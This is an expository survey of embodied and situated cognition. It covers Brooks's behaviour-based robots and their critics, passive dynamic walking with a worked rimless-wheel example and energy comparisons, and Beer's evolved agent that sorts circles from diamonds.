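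Brooks designed the 1989 network by hand, and it did not learn. He compared its stages to evolution, which equips most animals with skills they never have to learn. In Ziemke's terms, this version of Genghis had physical embodiment without historical embodiment, because the designer had found the regularities and wired them in. It is therefore evidence that a robot can walk and follow people without a world model, but not that a system has to act in order to learn. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (1990), Pattie Maes and Brooks had Genghis learn from positive and negative feedback to coordinate its leg behaviours and walk forward. That experiment shows that a robot can learn by acting, but not that it has to act in order to learn.

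### The world as its own model

Brooks's best-known claim is that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so Brooks argued that a robot needs only to sense the right parts of it often enough. Such a robot largely avoids the frame problem because it has few or no stored statements to update.

Herbert, another MIT robot, shows how this can work over a longer task. It wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from desks. The modules that produced its behaviours sent one another no messages. A laser-based can finder drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can, and the arm started to move when its own units detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. The robot's position served the purpose that a stored fact such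 as "can ahead" would have served in Shakey.

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks made a broader case against symbolic AI. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) summarises his complaint that researchers had defined tidy formal models of the world, assumed that the senses could supply them, and then solved planning and learning problems that existed only inside those models. Some readers thought Brooks rejected all internal representation. He later denied this and accepted partial models of the world, in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020). He objected instead to a complete, central description made up of named objects.

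Brooks insisted on real robots in real surroundings because a researcher who types in a description of a room has already decided what matters in it, which may be the hardest part of the task. A physical robot has to get all its information through its sensors, so any shortcut in the design shows up in its performance.

Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while humans have been writing for less than 5,000 years. He inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move about and perceive its surroundings. He considered the alternative that symbols were the key invention and researchers can start from them, but rejected it because symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than his own. That comparison covers only the kinds of task at which his robots were best. The time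 evolution took is also a poor guide to how hard something is to engineer, because evolution was not directed towards producing writing. At most, the argument is a reason to work on perception and movement first.

### Tasks that need more than the current situation

Kirsh accepted that perception can guide a surprising amount of skilled activity. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the shapes of the piece and the gap determine whether a move is right, and a player never has to think several moves ahead. What he disputed was the claim, which he attributed to Brooks, that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. To have a concept, in Kirsh's sense, is to be able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider whether other things have it too. He listed five kinds of task in which current perception is not enough:

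- dealing with other agents whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- using information given from someone else's point of view, such as a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as working out how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, including much of language

Simple control loops might handle pouring and stirring tea, but serving it to guests also requires working out how many cups to bring and how to stack them so that they don't break on the way to the parlour.

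The MIT robots provide a partial test of Kirsh's argument. Genghis followed people without predicting anything, so not every task involving other agents needs concepts. Another robot, Toto, could travel to places it could not sense from where it was. As it explored, a separate group of control units came to represent each landmark, with links between the groups for neighbouring landmarks. When somebody pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread from that landmark's group along the links and guided the robot there. Toto had no central map, but it had lasting internal states that represented absent places. It could reach places beyond its current surroundings only because Brooks's group had given it this form of representation, which supports Kirsh.

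Brooks anticipated this objection and argued that researchers should judge a young method by what it attempts. He pointed out that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that an elephant is worth studying even though it does not play chess. This was a fair defence of the research in 1990, but it did not show that the method would extend to planning or language. Brooks himself listed coordinating more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

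Kirsh also argued that if a robot learns to recognise a drink can by a red streak and a shiny rim, that skill will not help it pick up a coffee cup. A more abstract description of both objects would let it use their similarity. This is a strong objection to doing without representations, but it leaves open whether a thinking system needs a body, since a robot might need one to acquire its concepts. Kirsh allowed that a system could have concepts without containing anything that looks like a symbol, so his argument does not require a return to hand-written logic.

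### Real surroundings without a body

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepted Brooks's aim of studying complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents had to be robots. He proposed software agents, or softbots, that work inside operating systems and databases. Experiments with softbots cost less, and researchers can avoid problems of physical sensing that he considered difficult but peripheral.

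*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) described one such agent, Rodney. It worked in UNIX, an operating system that users control by typing commands. Its motors were commands that change something, such as those that rename or compress a file, and its sensors were commands that report something, such as those that list a directory. When a user made a request, such as to compress all large, unused files at midnight, Rodney planned a series of commands, carried them out and tried alternatives if one failed.

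Rodney could not have a complete model of its surroundings, because other users were constantly creating, moving and deleting files. The designers therefore let a statement be true, false or unknown, and distinguished finding something out from making it true. Without that distinction, an agent told to find the file named "core-dump" could do so by renaming somebody's paper "core-dump". If it were then told to delete the file, it would delete the paper.

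This environment meets several of Brooks's demands, since it is real, it changes without warning, and the researchers did not build it to suit the agent. Rodney also had to look again instead of relying on its stored beliefs. But a directory listing gives the exact name of every file, whereas the objects in a camera image still have to be separated and named. Brooks considered that step the core of the problem, while Etzioni considered it peripheral. Brooks had already made a similar distinction in *New Approaches to Robotics*, where he described an airline reservation system as situated, because it deals directly with a changing world, but not embodied.

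Etzioni's reply therefore refutes the claim that only a robot can face a real and unpredictable environment. It does not show that a softbot could acquire the knowledge involved in walking or grasping. His softbot, Rodney, also does not support Brooks's view of world models, since it had a planner and a central store of beliefs.

Etzioni recalled in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup* that he had started the project in response to Brooks, and that the internet company Excite bought Netbot, a startup based on the project's technology, in 1997.

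### Were the robots symbol systems after all?

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) rejected the idea that symbolic theories cannot explain rapid interaction with a changing world. Herbert Simon had co-proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. Clancey's response, which has the same main title, quotes their claim that Brooks's creatures are "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

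Genghis meets at most part of Newell and Simon's definition. When a person walked past, the infrared units sent a message and the legs began to move, so the message arguably designated the person. But the definition also requires symbols to combine into larger expressions. The messages in Genghis were single values that replaced one another in registers. The balancing unit could add six of them, but no unit could build a structure like INROOM(BOX1, R2), whose meaning depends on its parts.

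Vera and Simon can count Genghis as a symbol system by dropping the requirement that symbols combine. But then a thermostat also qualifies, and the hypothesis that intelligence requires a symbol system rules out very little. Clancey made the related objection that people can model anything symbolically, so a symbolic model of a thing does not show that the thing itself works with symbols.

The label also matters less than it seems to whether a system needs a body. The control network of Brooks's first robot, Allen, was simulated on a separate computer, so the computation did not depend on the hardware that ran it. But the argument that symbolic systems need no body also depends on their inputs being ready-made descriptions, and Genghis's inputs included forces produced by its own previous step.

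### What the criticism changed

Müller (2013), in *20 years after the embodied mind*, argued that critics like Brooks had pushed defenders of the symbolic approach to change their position but had not refuted them. Some now applied the sense-plan-act model only to conscious decisions. Others gave up the idea that computation works on meaningful representations and held that cognition is the processing of tokens that have no meaning in themselves. If the tokens do need meaning, adding a robot body can connect them to the world.

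Müller separated three claims that people often treat as one:

| Claim | Müller's verdict |
|---|---|
| In humans and other natural agents, thought and feeling are bound up with the body. | True |
| Using the body well is a good way to build artificial agents. | Often true |
| Cognition is impossible without a body. | Probably false |

Genghis is good evidence for the engineering claim that robots can act without a detailed world model. It walked using 57 simple units, though one might have expected walking to need a detailed model of the legs. It provides little evidence that emergent approaches need a body, because it had one and so doesn't show whether a system without a body would fail.

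Müller's case that cognition does not need a body was incomplete. He pointed to plans to simulate whole brains and to build general-purpose AI, but neither had produced a working example. He cited the neuroscientist Christof Koch's remark that nobody knew what the 302 neurons of a tiny worm were doing. He also allowed that a body might be necessary if cognition turns out to require grounded symbols.

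### Where layered control survives

Layered reactive control had its greatest commercial success in household cleaning. Colin Angle, who had built most of the electronics for Genghis, founded iRobot with Brooks and Helen Greiner in 1990. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, launched in 2002, had no map, but it could clean a room well enough by spiralling, following walls and turning away from whatever it bumped into. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to build a map. This gave the robot the memory it needed to keep track of what was already clean, so it could work in orderly rows and, after recharging, return to where it had stopped.

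During the 1990s, many designers of other robots made fast reactive behaviours the lowest level of a larger system, with a planner at the top and a middle level that switched the behaviours on and off. The lowest level could stop the robot before a collision without waiting for the planner. Shakey's reflex of halting when a touch sensor made contact was an earlier, small example of this arrangement.

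Layered control on its own never extended to conversation, unfamiliar multi-step instructions or the general handling of objects, partly because so much had to be designed by hand. Brooks had named the automatic construction of behaviours as an open problem, and researchers have since made most progress on it by training neural networks. Many legged robots now walk using controllers that learned by trial and error in simulation before running on a physical machine. These controllers still react to the ground many times a second, as Genghis did, but they learn much of their skill in the kind of artificial surroundings that Brooks distrusted.

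## Passive walking machines: what body shape can do by itself

In the late 1980s Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer at Simon Fraser University in Canada, built a two-legged machine that had no controller for its gait, whereas Genghis needed a network of control units to walk. Once somebody had started the machine on a gentle slope, its legs swung forward and took its weight in turn. McGeer called this passive dynamic walking. Gravity supplied the energy and the mechanism itself produced the pattern of movement, which bears directly on whether the shape of a body can do part of a controller's work.

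McGeer got the idea from a toy that waddles down ramps, rocking sideways to lift its feet. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a simpler machine with stiff legs about half a metre long, curved feet and a free hinge at the hip. To stop it falling sideways, he gave it two outer legs that moved together and alternated with a single centre leg, much as a person walks on crutches. It walked down a 2.5% slope at 0.46 metres per second.

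McGeer's 1988 report, also titled *Passive Dynamic Walking*, explains that this first machine used small motors to retract the swinging foot, because a stiff leg would otherwise scrape the ground as it swung forward. The motors did not drive the legs forward, but they wasted about 3 joules per step, 15 times the energy used by the walking itself. Later accounts, such as Hoffmann and Pfeifer's *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (2012), often say that such walkers have no motors, sensors or computer. That is not quite true of the first machine, but it is true of McGeer's later walker, whose knees bent passively and lifted the feet clear.

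### Why a wheel without a rim keeps rolling

McGeer explained the energy of walking with a rimless wagon wheel, which rolls on the ends of its spokes. The wheel loses speed whenever a spoke lands, so it soon stops on level ground, but on a slope it can settle into a steady roll. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, derives this behaviour by assuming that all the mass is at the hub, that the spokes neither slip nor bounce, and that support passes instantly from one spoke to the next.

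Let *l* be the length of a spoke, *a* half the angle between neighbouring spokes, *γ* the slope and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Let *s* be the square of the wheel's angular speed just after a spoke has landed. (The square is convenient because the energy of motion is proportional to it.) After the next landing, the new value is:

*s(next) = cos²(2a) × [s + 4(g/l) sin a sin γ]*

- *s* is what the wheel has at the start of the step.
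- *4(g/l) sin a sin γ* is what the slope adds. Between landings the hub moves a distance of 2*l* sin *a* along the slope, so it drops by 2*l* sin *a* sin *γ*. Gravity turns this lost height into speed, and the amount added to *s* is the same however fast the wheel is rolling.
- *cos²(2a)* is the fraction that survives the landing. Just before it, the hub is moving at right angles to the old spoke. The new spoke stands at an angle of 2*a* to the old one, and the ground stops whatever part of the motion points along the new spoke. The remaining speed is cos(2*a*) times the old speed, so its square is cos²(2*a*) times the old square.

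Take a wheel with eight spokes, each 1 metre long, on a slope of 0.08 radians (about 4.6 degrees). Then *a* is 22.5 degrees, cos²(2*a*) is 0.5, and the slope adds about 1.20 per step. If the wheel starts too fast, with *s* at 2.0, it slows down as follows:

| Step | *s* at the start | After the slope has added 1.20 | After the landing has halved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
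| 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The values approach 1.20, where the slope adds exactly what the landing removes. The distance from 1.20 halves at each step: 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. A wheel that starts slightly too slowly, at 1.0, speeds up to 1.10, 1.15 and 1.17. The motion is stable even though no part of the wheel measures or corrects its speed. The slope adds a fixed amount while the landing removes a fixed fraction, so the wheel loses more than it gains when it is too fast and less when it is too slow.

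After each landing the hub has to rise over the new spoke before it can fall again, so *s* must be more than 2(*g*/*l*)[1 − cos(*a* − *γ*)], or about 0.95 here. A slower wheel falls back, rocks between two spokes and comes to rest. On a gentler slope of 0.06 radians, the first formula gives a steady value of 0.90, but the wheel would need about 1.07 to get over each spoke, so it stops even after a fast start.

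### From spokes to legs

Unlike the wheel, which always has another spoke in place, a two-legged machine has to bring its free leg forward in time. In a passive walker the free leg swings like a pendulum, so the distribution of its mass sets the timing. In McGeer's simplest two-legged model, a step takes about two-thirds of the leg's natural pendulum period, regardless of step length. If too much of the leg's mass is near the hip, the leg swings too slowly to catch the machine as it falls forward.

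McGeer calculated how his test machine would recover from small disturbances. An error in speed shrank to 70% of its size with each step, and an error in the swing of the free leg almost vanished after one step. A mismatch between step length and speed took longest to disappear. It made the steps alternately too long and too short, and shrank to only 83% of its size with each step.

The machine recovered only if conditions were close to right. Many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the starting speed of the supporting leg, although McGeer found that people could start his machine by hand with little practice. A little friction in the hip could stop the machine from walking, so he fitted ball bearings. Shifting the legs' mass forward or backward by a few millimetres noticeably changed how the machine started.

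The gait looks human, and physiological recordings lend some support to the resemblance. Tedrake reports that the muscles of a person's swinging leg are fairly inactive except at the beginning and end of the swing. McGeer also compared the model with his own walking. He stood on a ledge, let one leg dangle and timed its swing at about 1.4 seconds, which meant that a passive gait would have given him steps of about 0.9 seconds. But his actual steps took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, so his muscles must have been moving his legs much faster than they would have swung by themselves.

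### Replacing the slope with motors

Teams at Cornell University, Delft University of Technology and MIT later built robots that used small power sources instead of the slope. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three that could walk on level ground.

The Cornell robot pushed off with one ankle as the other foot landed. Its hip had no motor, and its control program was 68 lines long. The Delft robot used air-powered artificial muscles at the hip and about 30 lines of code. The only thing it sensed was when a foot touched the ground. The MIT robot had motors at its ankles and learned how to use them.

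Engineers compare such machines by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the weight and the distance travelled. The result has no units, and a lower figure is better. The total cost counts all the energy used, including what the electronics consume, while the mechanical cost counts only the work done by motors or muscles. These were the figures in 2005:

| Walker | Total cost | Mechanical cost |
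|---|---|---|
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | not given |
| Honda's ASIMO | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |

ASIMO was then one of the most advanced humanoid robots, and its computer continuously controlled every joint angle. Its energy figures are estimates. In an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004), the researchers calculated the total from ASIMO's weight, battery capacity and walking speed. They then halved it to get the mechanical figure, guessing that the motors and gears turned about half the electricity into movement. That figure is 29 times the Cornell robot's, so it could be quite inaccurate and ASIMO's true figure would still be higher.

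In total energy used per unit of weight and distance, two of the three passive-based robots did worse than ASIMO, for reasons that had little to do with their gaits. The Delft robot lost most of its stored energy in reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot carried a powerful computer on a slow body weighing only 2.75 kilograms.

ASIMO could also turn, step sideways and use stairs. The Cornell robot could only walk forward, and at best it succeeded in about 30% of attempts. Its low energy use is evidence that a well-chosen body lets a robot make one movement with little energy, but not that such a robot can match a fully controlled one across many movements.

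Before the MIT team switched on any control, they checked that their robot could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked. They had left out knees to give the learning program fewer possibilities to search. The program then learned to walk on level ground within minutes, entirely by trial and error on the physical robot. This fits the claim of emergent approaches that a body affects what a system can learn, but it does not show that the program needed a physical body to learn.

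### How humanoids walk in 2025 and 2026

Many current humanoids learn this way in simulation, and engineers then transfer the trained controller to the real machine. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, used the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motor-driven joints. Its controller sets a target position for every joint 50 times a second. In this respect the G1 is much closer to ASIMO than to the Cornell robot. It can also walk forwards, backwards and sideways on command.

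Choi and colleagues used passive walking as a training aid without changing the robot's body. Early in training, they tilted gravity in the simulator by 5 degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, and rewarded it for doing little work with its motors. They then removed the tilt and the extra rewards for the rest of training. In simulated forward walking, the method cut the robot's mechanical energy use by 6.8% to 15.2%, depending on speed. When they left the tilt on throughout training and then tested the robot on level ground, its energy use at the highest speed doubled.

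On the physical G1, a standard controller had a forward cost of 0.58. The best controller, which combined the new method with recordings of human walking, lowered it to 0.44. These figures also count the work the joints do in absorbing energy, so they are not directly comparable with those of 2005. In simulation, about 70% of the total was work that added energy. If the same share holds for the physical robot, its best figure on the older measure is about 0.3, or five to six times the Cornell robot's. Neither figure for the G1 includes the energy used by its computer or the electrical losses in its motors.

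*ECO* (2026) helps separate the body's contribution from the controller's by comparing three controllers on BRUCE, a physical humanoid, at similar speeds. A controller trained with a limit on its energy use needed about a sixth of the motor energy of one that repeatedly planned its movements from a model, and less than half that of one trained by a standard method. The body was the same in each case, so control alone can make a large difference to energy use.

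*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion* (2026) compares two robot models with different bodies. The model with passive body dynamics learned to walk using 17.0 kilojoules, while the model driven by torques at its joints used 63.6. The passive model also coped better with descending slopes, though neither model walked as far up a 3-degree slope as it did on level ground. Each model learned its own way of walking, so the energy saving came from both the body and a controller that had learned to use it.

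### Does the body compute?

Some researchers use the term *morphological computation* when a body's shape and materials take over work that a brain or controller would otherwise do. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) gives the passive walker as a well-known example. Hoffmann and Pfeifer also used the term in 2012, but Hoffmann has since argued against taking it literally.

In *The body is not there to compute* (2025), Hoffmann calls the passive walker "pure physics walking". In his view it does not compute, because nobody designed it to, unless every physical process counts as computation. He accepts that a good body makes control simpler, but considers it only a metaphor to say that the controller has handed some of its computation to the body.

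The rimless wheel supports his argument. An engineer could program a motor-driven wheel to keep a steady speed by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. The wheel on the slope has no stored target and compares nothing, so it makes the calculation unnecessary rather than carrying it out in another material.

*Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a stricter definition. A physical computer must have ways to encode inputs, decode outputs and program what happens in between. This definition excludes the passive walker but includes a four-legged robot that also walks without electronics. In that robot, a ring of three soft valves turns steady air pressure into a sequence of pulses that move the legs. Another valve can reverse the sequence, which makes the robot walk the other way.

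Under this definition, whether something computes depends partly on how people use it. Someone could use the wheel as a crude calculator by letting its starting speed stand for a number, choosing the slope and spokes to suit a particular sum, and reading the answer from its speed three steps later. A person who only wants the wheel to reach the bottom of the slope is not using it to calculate.

The case that a body computes is stronger in *physical reservoir computing*, which treats a flexible body as a neural network with fixed connections (*Haptic Perception via the Dynamics of Flexible Body*, 2025). When pushed, the body deforms in a complicated way that depends on recent pushes as well as the present one. Sensors record the deformation, and researchers train only the final stage, which combines the sensor readings into an answer. Wang and colleagues describe a soft robot arm that uses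 strain gauges in its body to identify the load it is carrying.

Hoffmann accepts that soft bodies can work as reservoir computers, but says that the examples so far are demonstrations and not practical technology. That objection is to their usefulness and doesn't challenge the claim that they compute. Unlike a passive walker, then, a soft body with a trained readout does compute.

Whether we call what the walker's legs do "computing" matters to the dispute between the two approaches. If the legs were only computing, then on the symbolic approach a laptop could replace them. A laptop can simulate the rimless wheel and produce the series 2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, but it doesn't move. Anyone who thinks the body contributes something a computer cannot replace therefore has good reason to agree with Hoffmann.

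### Is walking a form of cognition?

*System 0/1/2/3* places the passive walker in a theory of cognition. Psychologists often distinguish the fast, automatic System 1 from the slow, deliberate System 2. The theory adds a System 0 beneath them for what the body does through physical interaction.

A rimless wheel that returns to its steady speed after a push fits one part of the emergent approach, its account of perception as a change of state that keeps a system stable. But the emergent approach also expects a cognitive system to help maintain itself and to build up knowledge, and a passive walker does neither. After a thousand walks it is the same as before, apart from wear, so it lacks what Ziemke calls historical embodiment.

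There is also little reason to count the walker's walking as cognition if cognition means coping with circumstances that a system's designers did not plan for. The walker recovers from small pushes, but it works only on slopes at certain angles, a range of environments that Hoffmann and Pfeifer call extremely narrow.

The walker is still important evidence that a walking machine's mechanics can determine how much its controller has to do. Shakey's designers had considered the mechanics of limbs irrelevant to their research, and they may have been right for planning a route between rooms. But for walking, an engineer who chooses the body well can write a much simpler program.

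None of this shows that thinking needs a body. A machine needs a body to walk whichever theory of cognition is correct, because walking is moving a body. Extending the argument to thought would require showing that reasoning also depends on the mechanics of limbs or something like them. Hoffmann and Pfeifer do not extend it as far as planning, abstract reasoning or language. They suggest that a robot could get closer to these abilities by learning *forward models*, which predict how its actions will change what it senses. Forward models are internal representations, which the passive walker lacks.

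McGeer described passive models as "only the easy part of the design problem". Legs are useful mainly on difficult ground, where a machine has to find footholds and plan a path. The Cornell robot could do neither, and once it was walking steadily, its run usually ended when it walked into a wall or off the edge of the table.

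## A simulated agent that tells circles from diamonds

A passive walker shows how much a body can do without a controller, but walking down a slope is hardly cognition. Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University, wanted an example that was simple enough to analyse in detail but still raised questions about cognition, so he chose sorting objects into categories. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds.

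This work belongs to the dynamical branch of the emergent approach. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that cognitive scientists model the mind on the governor of a steam engine instead of on a computer. When the engine speeds up, a spindle turns faster and the balls attached to it rise. This partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. Like the rimless wheel, the governor keeps a steady speed without calculating a correction. Dove notes, however, that some researchers argue that the governor contains representations.

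### The agent and its task

The agent's body is a circle 30 units across that can move only left and right. Objects fall towards it, starting up to 50 units to either side. The circles are 30 units wide. The diamonds are squares with 30-unit sides, standing on one corner, so they are about 42.4 units wide.

The agent sees with seven rays spread over 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also act on one another. The interneurons feed two motor neurons that push the body in opposite directions. The network is symmetric from left to right.

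Beer used an evolutionary search to set the connection strengths and the other properties of the neurons. The search varied these settings over many generations and favoured networks with higher scores, while the agent's body and eye stayed the same. A network scored well if, over 24 trials, the agent finished close to the centre of each circle and far from the centre of each diamond. The score did not depend on how the agent did this.

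Beer ran the search 14 times with small variations, and seven runs produced agents that averaged over 90%. He analyzed the best agent, which after 80 generations scored 99.83% on its 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 further trials with random starting positions.

### One system of equations

Each neuron in the network follows this equation:

*τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ*

- *sᵢ* is the state of neuron *i*, and *dsᵢ/dt* is the rate at which it changes.
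- *τᵢ* is the neuron's time constant. A larger value makes it respond more slowly.
- *wⱼᵢ* is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A positive value excites neuron *i* and a negative value inhibits it.
- *θⱼ* is a bias, which sets how easily neuron *j* becomes active, and *gⱼ* is a gain, which sets how sharply its output responds.
- *σ(z)* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into an output between 0 and 1.
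- *Σⱼ* means that the neuron adds up the contributions of all the neurons connected to it.
- *Iᵢ* is the input from outside the network. Only the seven sensory neurons have one, and it depends on the object's shape and position.

Two more equations describe the object's position relative to the agent:

*dx/dt = 5[σ(s₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(s₁₄ + θ₁₄)]*

*dy/dt = −3*

Here *x* is the object's horizontal distance from the agent's midline, *y* is its height above the agent, and neurons 13 and 14 are the motor neurons. If their outputs are 0.8 and 0.6, *x* increases by 1 and the object falls by 3 in each unit of time. The object moves to the right in the agent's view because the agent is moving to the left.

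Two systems are coupled when the equations for each contain a term that depends on the other. Here, the object's position affects the sensory neurons, and the motor neurons affect the object's relative position. The agent can change its position relative to the object, and therefore what reaches its eye next, but it can't change how the object falls.

The 14 neuron states and two position values form one dynamical system because, for a given object, these 16 numbers together determine how each of them will change. The network's equations alone are not enough to predict what the network will do, because its inputs depend on where the object is, which depends partly on what the network has just done.

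An agent described in this way could still be computing. Beer defines a dynamical system as any system with a set of possible states and a rule for moving between them over time, and he includes Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The disagreement with the symbolic approach is over which description explains the behaviour.

### How the agent tells the shapes apart

The agent first moves so that the object is near the centre of its view. It overshoots, turns back and overshoots again, scanning the object from side to side. With a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent is underneath it. With a diamond, the agent starts similarly, but at the second turn it pauses and then moves further away. Scanning probably helps because a single reading from the seven rays differs little between the two shapes when they are far away.

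The overshooting results from delay in the neurons. Suppose a neuron has a time constant of 2 and its input changes to a new, steady value. After 2 units of time, the neuron has gone only 63% of the way to its new state, and the object has fallen 6 units. The agent's movements therefore lag behind the object's position. Performance dropped sharply when Beer made the interneurons respond faster, so the delay is useful.

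Beer then worked out how the agent would eventually move if an object stayed fixed at each point in its view. This gave a map of zones where the agent moves towards the object, zones where it moves away, and a zone around the midline where it stops. The stopping zone begins where the middle five rays all hit the object, because inhibition in the network then outweighs excitation.

The object's width determines where these zones lie. If the rays are evenly spaced, the stopping zone begins about 85 units above the agent for an object as wide as the circle, and about 120 units above it for one as wide as the diamond. Because objects fall 3 units per unit of time, the wider one reaches its stopping zone about 12 time units sooner. The zones for moving away are also larger and higher for a diamond. At the second turn, a circle is still in a zone where the agent moves back towards it, while a diamond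 has already entered one where the agent moves away.

Tests with other shapes confirmed that width was the main cue. The agent generally caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided wider ones, whether they were diamonds, ellipses or flat lines. But it also caught some objects about 40 units wide. Beer explained that circles normally settle in the stopping zone the fourth time they cross the midline, while these wider objects settle there at the third crossing. He predicted that the agent would also catch two groups of still wider objects, which would settle at the second crossing and, for the widest, the first. When he tested diamonds up to 100 units wide, the agent did catch them in two more ranges, one from about 48 to 55 units and the other starting at about 59.

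Dove reports that some critics of dynamical accounts say their equations describe behaviour without explaining it. Beer's successful prediction is a good answer in this case, because it came from an account of how the parts interact and concerned objects not used in the search.

The sorting depends on the object's position as well as its shape and the agent's network. When Beer held objects still 75 units above the agent, it centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At 50 units it did the reverse, with the same network and shapes. In a normal trial, the agent would already have caught or avoided an object by the time it reached that height. The object's starting position also matters. The agent cannot avoid a diamond that starts exactly above it, because its body, network and surroundings are symmetrical and nothing moves it to one side. Beer concluded that the network by itself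 does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds.

This finding is about the agent's method rather than the task, because a program given the object's width as a number could tell circles from diamonds with one comparison and no body. Somebody else would have to measure the width for it, and the symbolic argument depends on the assumption that somebody can.

### When does the agent decide?

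To find out when the agent committed to catching or avoiding an object, Beer switched circles and diamonds at different points during the fall. If the switch did not change the final response, he counted the agent as already committed.

With a circle, the agent was uncommitted at first, largely committed during the first scan, and uncommitted again during later scans except when it changed direction. It became reliably committed only at about time 38, near its final turn. With a diamond, it was fairly committed by time 27, though it sometimes wavered afterwards. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent had decided before it acted.

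In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark objected that Beer counted only irreversible commitments as decisions, whereas people can decide firmly and then change their minds. He imagined a child who plays the same task as a video game, makes a wrong move and knows at once that it is wrong. Her judgement can differ from her movement, but Beer's agent has no judgement apart from its movement, so it cannot recognise its own mistakes. Clark suspected that an agent that really knew the difference between the shapes would have internal states that stood for them.

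Beer found no neuron or combination of neurons that appeared to represent a circle, a corner or a width, and the same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. When he cut the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 just as circles entered the stopping zone, the agent overshot and avoided them. The connection matters to the behaviour, but Beer denied that this made it a representation.

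Beer's results are weak evidence against representations in general. The object is always in view, so the agent, unlike Brooks's robot Toto, never has to deal with something absent. Beer accepted that there was some truth in this criticism. He also cautioned that he had analysed only one agent and that others might solve the task differently.

Later researchers have varied the agents and the tasks. Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (*Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*) compared purely reactive agents with others in a model of active categorical perception, following up a finding that a reactive agent can sometimes cope when identical sensor readings require different responses. Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (*Active categorical perception of object shapes in a simulated anthropomorphic robotic arm*) studied how an agent can recognise shapes by touch. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo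 (*The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*) evolved agents that interact with one another. None of these tasks requires the kind of judgement that Clark attributed to the child.

### Part of cognition or only a cause?

Beer's agent shows concretely what it means to say that the body has a constitutive role in cognition, as part of the process and not only a cause of it. Dove explains the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is an ingredient. The question is whether the agent's moving body is more like the baking powder, an ingredient, or the oven, an outside cause.

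In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse many defenders of the constitutive claim of committing the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a cognitive process because it is causally connected to one. To illustrate the fallacy, they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and supply the answer they think their opponents must give: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Their other example is a bowling ball, whose spin depends on its contact with the lane but does not extend into the lane.

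In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa argued that even the simplest forms of the fallacy are more common than his opponents realise. His warning applies to Beer's agent because the same set of equations describes both the neurons and the object's fall. If appearing in those equations were enough to make something part of the agent's cognition, the diamond's fall would be part of it too.

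One reply is that something causally connected to a cognitive process constitutes part of it only if the influence runs both ways. When somebody works out an idea on paper, what they write affects what they think next, which affects what they write. The scratching of the pencil is also an effect of the writing, but it doesn't affect what they think. In Beer's equations, this test includes the agent's sideways movement, which affects the network and is affected by it, but excludes the object's fall, which the agent cannot influence.

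Another reply distinguishes being part of a cognitive system from being a place where cognition happens. A neuron is part of a brain even if no thinking happens inside it. The body could likewise be part of the system that sorts the shapes without doing any sorting by itself. This answers the joke about the pencil, because a pencil could be part of a cognitive system without thinking.

Adams and Aizawa also propose a test for cognition, which is that it involves states whose meaning does not come from somebody else's thoughts. A thought passes, but a written word fails because people gave it its meaning. Clark answered that much of what happens in a brain has no such meaning either, so a cognitive system can include parts that lack it. But if Beer is right that nothing in his agent's network represents anything, both its neurons and its body fail the test. Adams and Aizawa could then deny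 that the agent has any cognition for its body to be part of.

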